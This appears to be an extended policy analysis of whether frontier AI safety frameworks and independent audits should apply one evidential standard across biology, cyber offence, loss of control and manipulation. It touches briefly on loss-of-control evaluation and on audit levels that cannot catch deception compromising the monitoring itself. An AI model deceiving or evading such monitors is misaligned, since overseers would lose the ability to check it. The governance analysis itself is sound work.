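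*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives the charitable reading of the wider revision. According to the paper, Anthropic argued that some of its old commitments made sense only if competitors matched them. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, but it did not lower any safeguard already in place.

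The omission had a visible effect in April 2026. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, a level at which its framework requires strong security controls, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared the same month, but the Responsible Scaling Policy contained no cyber threshold for it to trigger. Accounts differ on how the two models scored on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, so the scores are a poor basis for ranking them. Both were among the strongest cyber models of their time, but only OpenAI had published a High cyber level that it could be held to.

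Anthropic's main safety policy had no cyber threshold, so Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without crossing one. The company still restricted access to selected organisations as a safeguard.

The compliance framework may have contained such a threshold in April, since Anthropic reported in November that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered "Tier 2" for cyber offence. Outsiders can't easily find out, because Anthropic has withdrawn earlier versions from the site that hosts the framework. Zhu counts four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, of which the first three have been withdrawn. Readers can see the company's list of changes but can't check it against the old texts.

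### The wider record of revisions

Zhu's study covers more than these two cases, tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks by seven developers. Of the 306 commitments in the older versions that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to a less binding place. For eight of the revisions, the developer gave an account of what had changed. These accounts failed to identify 64% of the substantive changes, omitting 30% entirely and naming only a general class of commitment for the other 34%. They failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

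These figures have limitations. Zhu counted a commitment as weaker if it became stronger in one way and weaker in another, although the share is still 70% without such cases. Language models did much of the sorting under Zhu's rules, and no second person sorted the changes independently. Zhu doesn't infer intent, since the people who write change logs may simply describe the new measures they are proud of. A weaker commitment is also usually not a reclassification. The study still supports the second premise, because it shows how much developers can change without readers of the developers' own accounts noticing.

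None of this shows that a developer has ever relabelled a finding to escape a stricter test. The documented changes are to the categories and thresholds themselves, and the companies published all the new texts.

### Findings that fit two domains

Relabelling is easiest when a finding belongs in two domains. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, for example, provided evidence about both cyber offence and loss of control. CSIS distinguishes the two by what evaluators ask. For cyber offence, they ask what the model enables someone, or the model itself, to accomplish. For loss of control, they ask whether it behaves as its developers and users intended. A model can be dangerous while obeying its user, or disobey without being dangerous, but evaluators can use the same log of events to answer both questions.

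The category that brings more duties differs by company. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity, with two thresholds and required safeguards, but treats long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as research categories. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings but none for cyber offence. If both companies wanted to avoid the category with more duties, OpenAI would classify an event that could fit either category as loss of control, and Anthropic would classify it as cyber offence.

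OpenAI limits this choice of domain by defining autonomous replication to cover only harm done without abilities it tracks elsewhere, so a model that spreads by hacking belongs under cybersecurity. It also requires a report on safeguards against misalignment once a model is rated High in any tracked category and can act alone for long periods. Such rules remove most of the gain from relabelling without requiring the same standard of evidence in every domain. Counting the event in both domains would have the same effect.

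### What equal standards leave unequal

The third premise, that one standard removes the gain from reclassification, holds only if the domains don't differ in other ways. Even under one standard, they can have different capability thresholds and require different safeguards at those thresholds.

Suppose a developer using OpenAI's framework demands 95% confidence in every domain. A model rated High in biology needs security controls and safeguards against misuse before release, while the only listed requirement for one rated High in self-improvement is security controls. A finding that a model speeds up laboratory research by writing its own analysis software might plausibly fit either domain. The developer would still prefer to classify it as self-improvement because the requirements that follow are lighter, even though the standard of proof is the same.

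Setting thresholds at different ability levels has a similar effect. If the cyber threshold is the skill of an expert attacker and the biology threshold is the ability to help a novice, a model of middling skill may fall below the first and above the second, however much confidence the standard requires. Equal standards would therefore prevent relabelling only between domains whose thresholds and safeguards are already about equally demanding.

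A common standard of evidence would do less to prevent the other kinds of reclassification. A developer gains nothing by redrawing categories if the new category has the same standard, but it still gains if the change puts a capability in a research category that has no threshold. If the developer drops a category, the standard no longer applies to it. The developer can also change the baseline without changing the standard, because requiring 95% confidence that a model adds little risk doesn't specify what the added risk is measured against.

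### How bank regulators hardened a boundary

Banking regulators faced a similar problem. A bank sorts its assets into a trading book, for those it expects to sell soon, and a banking book, for those it expects to keep, such as ordinary loans. It must hold capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, against both. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets the international rules, used different measures for the two books.

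Large banks could base their capital for the trading book on the loss they would exceed in only one ten-day period out of 100, multiplied by at least three. The rule assumed that a bank could sell a falling asset within ten days. For loans in the banking book, capital had to cover losses in all but one year out of 1,000. The same loan or bond could therefore require much less capital in the trading book, and which book it went in depended largely on whether the bank intended to trade it. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, banks placed large amounts of credit in the trading book. Much of it turned out to be impossible to sell quickly, and they lost heavily.

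The Committee responded in 2009 by adding a capital charge for defaults and downgrades in the trading book. It set the charge to cover losses in all but one year in 1,000, the same level as in the banking book. This made the standard uniform only for the risk that both books share, and they kept separate measures for everything else.

In 2016 the Committee tightened the boundary. It listed kinds of assets that belong in the trading book unless the supervisor agrees otherwise. Once a bank has assigned an asset, it may move it only in exceptional circumstances, with the supervisor's approval and public disclosure, and a change of intention is not enough. If the move would lower the capital requirement, the bank must keep holding the difference in capital, which removes the gain from moving the asset, whatever the two standards are.

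The parallel supports a uniform standard only where two categories contain the same risk. Cyber offence and loss of control come closest to this, as they do under the trade rules. Biology and manipulation are more like a mortgage and a currency bet, for which the Committee kept different measures.

A rule like the surcharge would also be harder to write for AI. A bank can calculate the difference in capital exactly, but there is no unit for the difference between two standards of proof. A simpler rule could hold a finding that moves to another domain to the stricter of the two standards. But someone other than the developer would have to see the move, and AI regulators mostly lack the inspection powers that bank supervisors have. A developer can also drop a domain from its own policy, which a bank can't do with its banking book.

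### How often misfiling has to happen

The missing premise compares the wrong decisions that a uniform standard causes in some domains with the escape of some models from the right test under domain-specific standards. The cost ratios from the first section can show how the two trade off, if one assumes a ratio and a probability of danger for each domain. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

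Suppose a developer has three models, each of which raises concern in a different domain.

| Domain | Probability of danger | C_FN : C_FP | Action threshold | Cost of restricting | Cost of not restricting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5% | 99:1 | 1% | 0.95 | 4.95 |
| Cyber offence | 15% | 3:1 | 25% | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Manipulation | 30% | 1:1 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.30 |

With the correct threshold in each domain, the developer restricts the biology model and releases the other two, for a total expected loss of 0.95 + 0.45 + 0.30 = 1.70. With a single 1% threshold, it restricts all three, for a total of 0.95 + 0.85 + 0.70 = 2.50. The strict uniform rule adds 0.80 to the expected loss, all from needlessly restricting the cyber offence and manipulation models.

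Now let the developer sometimes present the biology model as a cyber case. Its 5% probability of danger is far below the 25% threshold, so it goes out unrestricted, at a cost of 4.95 instead of 0.95. Each misfiling adds 4.00. If this happens a fraction *m* of the time, domain-specific standards cost 1.70 + 4.00*m* on average. The strict uniform rule is cheaper when

1.70 + 4.00*m* > 2.50,

which means that *m* must exceed 20%.

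This result holds only if the single standard is the strict one. A single 10% threshold would release the biology model and restrict the other two, for a total loss of 4.95 + 0.85 + 0.70 = 6.50. That is worse than the loss of 5.70 under domain-specific standards with misfiling every time. The 10% threshold is the kind of compromise between domains that one might expect from a negotiation, and it is the worst choice in this example.

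The break-even rate also depends on the chance that the biology model is dangerous and on the mix of models. If that chance were 10%, each misfiling would add 9.00, and the uniform rule would do better once misfiling exceeded about 9%. If it were 2%, each misfiling would add only 1.00, and the rate would have to exceed 80%. If the developer had five cyber models and five manipulation models for each biology model, the uniform rule would add 4.00 in needless restrictions and could not do better even if every biology model were misfiled.

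Outside checking further raises the rate of attempted misfiling at which a uniform rule becomes the better choice. If reviewers caught half of the misfiled cases and returned them to biology, developers would have to try to misfile more than 40% of the time to reach that point. Checking also takes resources, but the example suggests that a regulator who distrusts developers' filing should compare a uniform standard with better checking before adopting one.

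Nobody knows the real misfiling rate, and Zhu's 75% can't stand in for it because it is a share of changed commitments, not of findings. At most, we can say that the argument from reclassification is strongest when a model is quite likely to be dangerous in a high-stakes domain and its results could plausibly be filed under another. Biology is the obvious high-stakes domain, but few biology results look like cyber findings, so developers could probably misfile well below 20% of them unnoticed. Misfiling would be much easier between cyber offence and loss of control, but it would also do less harm because the correct standards for the two may not differ much.

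### Where the gaming would go

Critics of a uniform standard can accept all of this and still object that developers would adjust other things instead. If developers can no longer choose an easier standard of proof, they can word the threshold so that models cross it later, or leave the domain off the list.

Wording is a likely target, and companies already change it often. Zhu found 69 substantive changes to thresholds and triggers, and a recurring pattern of numbers being removed. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons shows how hard such changes are to judge. In February 2026, it covered systems that could significantly help groups such as an expert-backed team with moderate resources cause damage far beyond COVID-19. By July, it covered systems that could substitute for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have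 to recruit, where the damage could be comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

The July threshold requires less damage than February's but probably more help, so whether it is easier or harder to cross depends on the model. Anthropic's verdict that Mythos 5.2 is below the July threshold doesn't settle whether it would have been below February's, even if the company was equally sure each time. A uniform 95% standard would apply to both wordings without distinguishing between them.

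Companies can also adjust what a safeguard has to withstand. In May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote to its security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. The amendment extended the exclusion to sophisticated insiders generally and to any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor. No standard of evidence would have prevented it, because it changed the claim the company had to prove.

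A strict uniform standard may even strengthen the incentive to drop domains where failures do less harm. In the example above, a developer with domain-specific standards releases its manipulation model and loses no sales to the manipulation category. Under a single 1% threshold borrowed from biology, the same category blocks the model, and 70% of the time the block is needless. This gives the developer a reason to argue that manipulation doesn't belong in a framework for catastrophic risks at all.

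Defenders of separate standards have a good reply to the worry that developers will leave domains off their lists. Anyone can spot a missing domain by comparing two tables of contents, and a regulator can forbid the omission, as the EU Code does by making four risks compulsory for its signatories. Having someone other than the developer choose the category would deal with relabelling. Neither remedy requires the domains to share a standard of proof.

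The reply doesn't cover changes in wording. To find out whether a threshold has moved, a regulator has to compare the old and new texts line by line, and developers' own accounts of their revisions often leave the change out. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every substantive change and its direction. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions for most of its revisions, though not for the one that dropped cyber offence.

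## The argument from comparable audits

A developer that marks up its own revisions still decides how to assess its models and what to publish, so outsiders may want an independent check. An auditor can examine systems and documents that the public can't see and publish a conclusion about them. Advocates of a uniform standard argue that these conclusions are much less useful if the standard of evidence differs between risk domains.

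### What an auditor's conclusion claims

An auditor states how confident she is, after a specified amount of work, that a claim contains no serious error. In AI, the claim may be that a model is below a capability threshold or that a company followed its own release procedure. The assurance level is her degree of confidence, based on the access she had and the work she did.

Accountants mainly use two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. ISAE 3000, the international standard for checking statements other than past financial accounts, uses these terms. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, then says that in her opinion the statement is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, she does less work, often mainly questioning staff and comparing figures, and accepts a higher risk of error. She then says only that nothing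 has come to her attention that makes her believe the statement is materially wrong.

The value of a negative conclusion depends on how hard the auditor looked for problems, just as the value of 20 failed trials in a row depends on how hard the evaluators tried to get the model to succeed. ISAE 3000 sets no percentage for either limited or reasonable assurance. Limited assurance can be anything from barely meaningful to just short of reasonable assurance, so even two limited-assurance conclusions about the same domain may not be comparable.

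An auditor can be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high assurance level does not necessarily reflect well on the company. The assurance level also differs from the evidential standard, which concerns what the developer had to show. For example, an auditor could establish with near certainty that a developer required 99% confidence in biology and only 80% in manipulation.

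### Four levels for AI companies

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers.

| Level | Duration and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Capabilities that take sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
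| AAL-2: moderate | Months; partial access to the internals of key systems; test logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3: high | Years; full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware supplies | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
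| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They concede that AAL-1 work wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards. They also call the costs very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assume large investments soon after January 2026.

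Their sample conclusions follow the accountants' two forms. The AAL-1 conclusion is negative: after three weeks of testing, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". At AAL-2 the auditor states positively that she reproduced the company's own capability tests and that it followed its release procedure. The second conclusion is firmer, but it is about the company's tests and procedure, and a company can follow its procedure and still release a dangerous model.

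A higher AAL also means the auditor looks at more of the company. AAL-1 concerns one system, while AAL-3 presumptively covers everything the company does. It is therefore awkward to assign AAL-3 to cyber offence and AAL-1 to manipulation in the same audit. An auditor who can inspect every model, log and internal message about safety to judge cyber offence already has most of the access she needs to judge manipulation. This is a practical reason to use one level within an audit, since the domains share much of the expense. But she may still lack a valid test of manipulation, which access can't provide.

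### From specialists to one judgement

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge an AI company as a whole, covering misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Few organisations have expertise in all of these, so a lead auditor would hire specialists, for instance in biosafety and security, and take responsibility for the result. If the biology team worked to 99% confidence and the manipulation team to 80%, the lead auditor would have no obvious confidence level for her overall judgement. Advocates of uniformity conclude that every specialist should work to the same standard.

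Suppose an auditor has spent a year on a developer's cyber risks, with full access, and puts the chance that her finding that they are acceptable is wrong at 2%. Suppose also that her team assessing manipulation risks had three weeks of queries, and that she puts the chance that its favourable finding is wrong at 20%. The probability that both risks are acceptable is then 78% if the errors are independent, and at most 80% even if they tend to occur together.

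Further work on cyber offence would hardly help, because complete certainty there would only bring the overall figure to 80%. Raising confidence about manipulation to 98% would bring the overall figure to 96%.

The auditor can therefore give limited assurance on the two risks together, or give high assurance on cyber offence and limited assurance on manipulation without an overall conclusion. She can't claim high assurance about the company. The separate conclusions are more informative, since the joint one doesn't reflect the year of work on cyber offence.

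Auditors already write reports that give different levels of assurance on different claims. A company that publishes its greenhouse gas emissions may buy reasonable assurance on emissions from its own sites and limited assurance on its suppliers' emissions, and the auditor writes a separate conclusion for each.

Financial auditors can also give an overall opinion when the evidence for one part is weak. If an auditor can't get enough evidence about an item that matters but doesn't affect the accounts as a whole, she approves them "except for" the possible effects of that item. If the gap could undermine the accounts as a whole, she gives no opinion. An AI auditor could likewise give high assurance on everything except manipulation. Readers would know where the audit was weak, although a company might prefer to advertise the high assurance without mentioning the exception.

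### Equal parts do not make an equal whole

The argument assumes that if every part of an audit meets the same standard, the overall conclusion meets it too. This is wrong when the conclusion is that every risk is acceptable, because the chances of error accumulate across the parts, as they do when testers examine several domains separately.

An auditor who wants to be 95% sure of four findings together could aim for the same confidence, above 95%, in each. If the errors are independent, she could also reach 95% with 99.5% in two domains, 99% in a third and 97% in the fourth. An overall level of 95% requires at least 95% for each finding, because the four together cannot be more certain than the least certain one, but above that minimum the levels can differ. If evidence is cheap in cyber offence and expensive in biology, she can save money by exceeding the minimum mostly in cyber offence.

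Financial audits work similarly. The auditor gives one opinion, with reasonable assurance, on a whole set of accounts, but tests some items much more than others. Auditing textbooks treat the risk of missing a serious error as the product of three probabilities: that the item contains one, that the company's own checks miss it, and that the auditor's tests miss it too.

Suppose a financial auditor accepts a 5% risk of an undetected error in each item, and the company's checks catch half of all errors. If an item is certain to contain an error, her tests can miss it no more than 10% of the time. If the chance of an error is 20%, they can miss it up to half the time. The remaining risk is the same for both items, but the first needs much more testing. An AI auditor could also test less in a domain where she had good evidence that earlier models were far below the threshold.

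### The case for different assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues suggest that different risks may call for different assurance levels. Lower levels may be appropriate when an audit error would have less severe consequences, because the extra confidence may not be worth the resources it requires. They consider higher levels appropriate for risks that worry people more and where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. The first two considerations resemble the cost rule. The third is institutional, but it also favours different levels, since the incentive to cut corners is presumably stronger where a restriction would cost the developer more sales.

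Cost is a weak reason for a developer to have its manipulation risks audited at AAL-1 rather than AAL-2. By the paper's estimates, AAL-2 costs at least $400,000 to $700,000 more, and a $1 million AAL-2 audit would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year.

A shortage of auditors is a better reason, particularly above AAL-2. If only a few teams can do the work, a team that spends months on manipulation is unavailable for biology. Requiring every domain to reach the same level could then spread these teams too thinly, or lower all audits to the level that the hardest domain allows.

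An auditor can also give AAL-2 assurance that a model is below the capability thresholds for both biology and cyber offence, even if one threshold is much easier to cross than the other. She can give the same level of assurance to a developer that required different strengths of evidence in the two domains, because the level describes her own work. A reader of two AAL-2 reports can therefore infer that the auditors had similar access and did similar work, but not that the two risks are equally low.

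Comparable audits give only limited support to the case for one standard of evidence. A common scale for auditors would be useful, as a shared reporting vocabulary is, but developers could adopt it and still demand stronger evidence in biology than in other domains.

### Abstraction errors

An auditor can be right about everything she examined and still give a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which she or her readers treat a finding about one part as enough to judge the whole. They describe four ways this happens.

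- Portfolio blindness: the auditor examines the flagship product, while the company also runs riskier internal models or special versions for particular customers.
- Configuration drift: the model stays the same, but the company adds a tool or relaxes a filter after the audit.
- Non-compositional safety: parts that are safe alone become dangerous together, for instance when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat gets software that lets it carry out long chains of actions.
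- Boundary mismatch: the public product is secure, but the place where the company stores the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) is not.

Different assurance levels can lead readers into the same mistake. Someone who sees "high assurance" on the front page may assume that it covers manipulation, which was tested for three weeks. Stating the level beside each finding would mostly prevent this.

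A uniform level may even encourage abstraction errors. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily examine what is most legible instead of what matters most. If every finding in a report had to meet a high standard, an auditor could comply by leaving out the domains where no test is good enough. Her strong findings would probably be mostly about cyber offence, and the report would omit manipulation. Including weak findings, labelled as weak, would be more useful than leaving those domains out.

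The argument for uniformity has more support where several risk domains depend on the same protections. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the company's filters, so safeguards in biology, cyber offence and manipulation all depend on the security of the same files. An auditor who needs high assurance about biology but only limited assurance about manipulation must still examine the security of the weights at the level biology requires, and she can use that work in her findings on manipulation. The same goes for monitoring systems and for the people who approve releases. For these shared parts, the audit should meet the strictest standard that any domain needs. Tests specific to one domain can still differ.

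### Outside reviews so far

Most of the outside reviews described earlier covered a single domain. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's conclusion about chemical and biological weapons, and METR reviewed its claims about automated AI research. The two organisations had different kinds of evidence, and nobody combined their work into a judgement on the company. Even if both had reported at the same assurance level, a reader would have had to judge how the two risks interact.

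One review that did cover several domains was the US and UK AI safety institutes' joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published in November 2024. The institutes tested the model's abilities in biology, cyber offence, and software and AI development, as well as its safeguards. They reported separate results for each, called them preliminary because of limited time and resources, and gave no overall verdict on the model's safety.

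Comparing the new model with earlier ones made the results easier to interpret together, because readers could see whether it had surpassed them in each domain. But a model that surpasses its predecessors in biology may still be far from dangerous there, while one that only matches them in cyber offence may already be close to the threshold.

### What the audit laws require

Three states of the law matter here: what Illinois requires, what California makes available, and what a federal bill would add.

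Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the requirement to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

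The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may restrict her notes and require her to read them on its premises. The Act doesn't expressly require access to the models, so an auditor might reach her conclusion without running any tests herself.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on safety frameworks, explain any material deviations, assess internal controls in detail and describe her methods. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

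The auditor makes one finding for all the risks that the Act covers, but the Act names no assurance level. It requires audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" for their rules for financial audits, under which an audit gives reasonable assurance. If the Act uses the phrase in the same sense, the auditor would need the same confidence about the developer's compliance in every domain.

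However, she would be confident only about compliance, not safety. Under the Act, developers define their own capability thresholds and must follow the frameworks they publish, so a developer could comply even if its framework required less confidence for cyber offence than for biology. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk matches California's, so it also mostly excludes manipulation. An Illinois audit could therefore have a uniform assurance level and still not cover manipulation, one of the EU Code's four risks.

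It is also unclear who will do the audits. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), Malackowski and Malackowski argue that the law requires a profession that does not yet exist. Without established practice, two auditors could interpret "substantially complied" differently, which would make audits harder to compare than any difference between domains would.

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, provides for the state to approve auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. A state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for these "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Two approved organisations could therefore assess the same model for the same risk in different ways, although each must report its methods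 every year.

The agency must also align its criteria with existing assurance standards where practicable, to "promote consistency, comparability, and reliability across regulatory and industry frameworks". This is the closest any of these laws comes to the argument from comparable audits, but it concerns comparability between frameworks and doesn't mention comparability between risk domains such as biology and manipulation.

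Earlier versions of the bill contained more of what advocates of uniformity want. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that one version listed cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; malign persuasion; and model autonomy together as risks that an approved body had to plan for. An analysis from the California State Assembly describes another version, in which a state commission would have written minimum compliance standards and more demanding "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum, whatever the domain. Legislators enacted neither the list nor the two sets of standards.

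A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must be independent of the company and provide a signed statement that they followed the law. Some of the rules don't apply to licensed accountants who meet certain conditions. The official digest mentions no assurance level, so readers may be able to learn from registration who did the audit, but not how confident to be in its conclusion.

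The federal bill goes further than either state. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, every very large developer would have to retain a licensed verification organisation that could inspect the developer's unredacted records at any time. The organisation could subcontract specialised parts of the work but would remain fully responsible for the result. The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act*, from the same office, defines an assessment as a review of whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate for "achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

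This is almost exactly the hypothetical audit in the argument, with several specialists and one responsible organisation. The plural "levels" allows a different acceptable level in each domain, and the definition doesn't specify how sure the organisation must be. To approve a developer, it would presumably have to be satisfied about every catastrophic risk, so its weakest finding would limit its confidence. A warning would require much less, because if the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk in just one domain, it would have to refer it to the government within 72 hours.

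## The objection from unequal costs, and whether one measure can work

An organisation that had to approve a developer for every catastrophic risk at once would need to decide how much doubt to accept about each risk. The main objection to a uniform standard is that this amount should depend on what happens if the organisation is wrong.

Suppose that tests of a model are inconclusive in both biology and manipulation. If the developer restricts a model that is safe in biology, some researchers lose a useful assistant for a while. If it clears a dangerous one, someone may use it to start an epidemic that kills millions, which no later correction can undo. In manipulation, the two errors do more similar amounts of harm. Restricting persuasive writing also affects people who want help with a campaign leaflet or a letter to their landlord, and a developer that wrongly clears a model can still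 intervene later. In cyber offence, a restriction takes a tool away from defenders as well as attackers. Doubt should therefore count heavily against a model in biology and less elsewhere. A regulator who gives it the same weight everywhere must either accept too high a chance of an epidemic or block a lot of harmless work.

The objection assumes only that some errors do far more harm than others, so it doesn't need exact estimates. SecureBio adds that waiting for firm proof is dangerous in biology, because the firmest proof would be an attack. In drug approval, by contrast, it says a missed finding does limited damage. It concludes that people will have to get used to acting on biological risk with less certainty than they expect in other fields.

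### What errors cost in each domain

Cyber offence has the best data. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate from early 2026 that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It includes direct losses, responses to attacks and spending on defence. The FBI received reports of only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, so relying on reported losses would greatly understate the cost of a missed danger. The cost of a needless restriction is much less clear, because nobody has measured how much harm defenders prevent by using the same models.

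Of the four domains, biology is probably where missing a danger would do the most harm and where that harm is hardest to estimate. Anterola and colleagues put the frequency of sophisticated biological attacks in modern times at effectively zero, so experts must reason about attacks that have not happened.

The part of loss of control that they cover is automated AI research. They consider it infeasible to model how this could lead to harm, because nothing like it has happened before. They expect faster AI progress to make the other risks worse by giving defences less time to adapt. A needless restriction would mainly slow the developer's own research.

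They don't cover manipulation, because they chose the domains that the main companies track. Others could therefore dispute the judgement that errors do less harm there. Someone who thinks a manipulated election can damage a country for decades would want a ratio well above 1:1.

So the ranking behind the objection is plausible, with biology at the top, but nobody has measured the ratios that the cost rule requires.

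### If the costs are uncertain

Defenders of uniformity can reply that a standard based on such rough estimates is arbitrary, and that developers would try to influence the estimates. Both points have force, but domains can need different thresholds even when the estimates are rough. Suppose the best estimate of the cost ratio is 99:1 in biology and 1:1 in manipulation, and either could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The correct action threshold then lies between 0.1% and 9% in biology and between 9% and 91% in manipulation. A single threshold of 9% would suit both domains only if both estimates were off by the full factor, in opposite directions.

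A uniform standard also implies an estimate of how bad one kind of error is relative to the other, and it applies the same estimate to every domain. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, notes that the usual 5% test can be the best choice for someone who considers one kind of error 19 times as bad as the other. If the loss also grows with how bad the approved product is, the weight rises to 102. A regulator who requires 95% confidence everywhere has therefore judged how bad errors about manipulation are, probably without saying so.

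The worry about influence is better founded, but developers can lobby over four standards as well as over one. They would gain more by weakening a single standard.

Another reply is to set the uniform standard at the strictest level that any domain needs. No domain would then get too little protection, but in the earlier example with three models this raised the expected loss by almost half. In cyber offence, a stricter rule is also not always safer. If a hospital's security team would have used the model to find a flaw that criminals later exploit, the restriction contributes to the harm.

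### Applicants who know more than the regulator

A third reply changes the purpose of the standard. So far, the regulator has been weighing the evidence about a model she receives, but her strictness also affects which models developers submit.

Tetenov analyses this for new drugs. A company knows whether its product is any good, and the regulator doesn't. The regulator first commits to a test. The company then decides whether to spend *c* on a trial, and it gains *b* if the regulator approves the product. If a bad product has a probability α of passing, a company that knows its product is bad expects to gain

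α × *b* − *c*.

The company therefore stays away if α is less than *c* / *b*. For example, if a trial costs a tenth of what approval is worth, these companies stay away when a bad product passes less than 10% of the time.

For an AI model, α is the probability of a false negative. (Drug regulators call this error a false positive, because their tests look for a benefit.)

The formula includes the applicant's gain and its cost of testing, but not the harm a bad product would do. If no company applies with a product it knows to be bad, the regulator has no such harm to weigh. Tetenov proves that a test below this limit gives the regulator the best result she can guarantee without knowing how many bad products there are. The limit is also close to the best rule for a regulator who believes that almost all potential products are bad. Tetenov finds this belief reasonable because anyone can produce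 an almost unlimited number of bad ideas.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same limit and illustrates it with a trial that costs $10 million and passes 5% of useless drugs. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to lose $5 million and does not apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million and applies. If there are then 20 useless drugs for each effective one, and an effective drug has an 80% chance of passing, one useless drug would be approved for every 0.8 effective ones, so 56% of approved drugs would be useless.

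They also apply the limit to three simplified versions of how the FDA, the American drug regulator, makes decisions, assuming a trial costs $50 million. The last column below is that cost divided by the probability in the middle column.

| Requirement | Probability that a useless drug passes | Profit above which bluffing pays |
|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| One trial with a strong result | 0.5% | $10 billion |
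| One success in two trials | 4.94% | About $1 billion |

Bates and colleagues describe the third version as looser than the FDA's usual practice. They also discuss an analysis that applies the unequal-costs objection to medicine. It weighed the costs of both errors and called for thresholds from 1% to 30%, depending on the class of drug. They reply that the analysis left out how companies would respond to a looser threshold.

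The formula is simple to derive, but its inputs are open to dispute. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, calculates a limit of about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually comes last before approval. With the $50 million cost that Bates and colleagues use, the same formula gives 5% for a profit of $1 billion and 0.5% for a profit of $10 billion. A regulator using this approach would replace a disputed estimate of harm with a disputed estimate of profit, though a company's accounts are easier to check than a forecast of deaths from a future attack.

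### One release, four tests

Both analyses concern one product with one test, whereas the release of an AI model may depend on tests in four domains. The reasoning can be extended. Suppose that a developer pays C for all the tests together and gains R if it may release the model, which requires passing every test. If it knows that the model is dangerous in biology, its chance of being allowed to release it is at most α_bio, the probability that the biology test wrongly passes a dangerous model. Bluffing doesn't pay if

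α_bio ≤ C / R.

The same limit applies to cyber offence, loss of control and manipulation, because C and R don't depend on which danger the developer is hiding. With $5 million of tests and a release worth $1 billion, the limit is 0.5% in every domain. The regulator also doesn't have to divide the permitted error among the four tests, because a dangerous model gets through only if the test for its own danger fails to detect it. She would have to divide it if each favourable finding mattered by itself.

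This is the best reply to the objection. It supports a uniform standard of confidence for a reason other than convenience and explains why differences in harm might not matter. But it depends on assumptions that fit AI models poorly.

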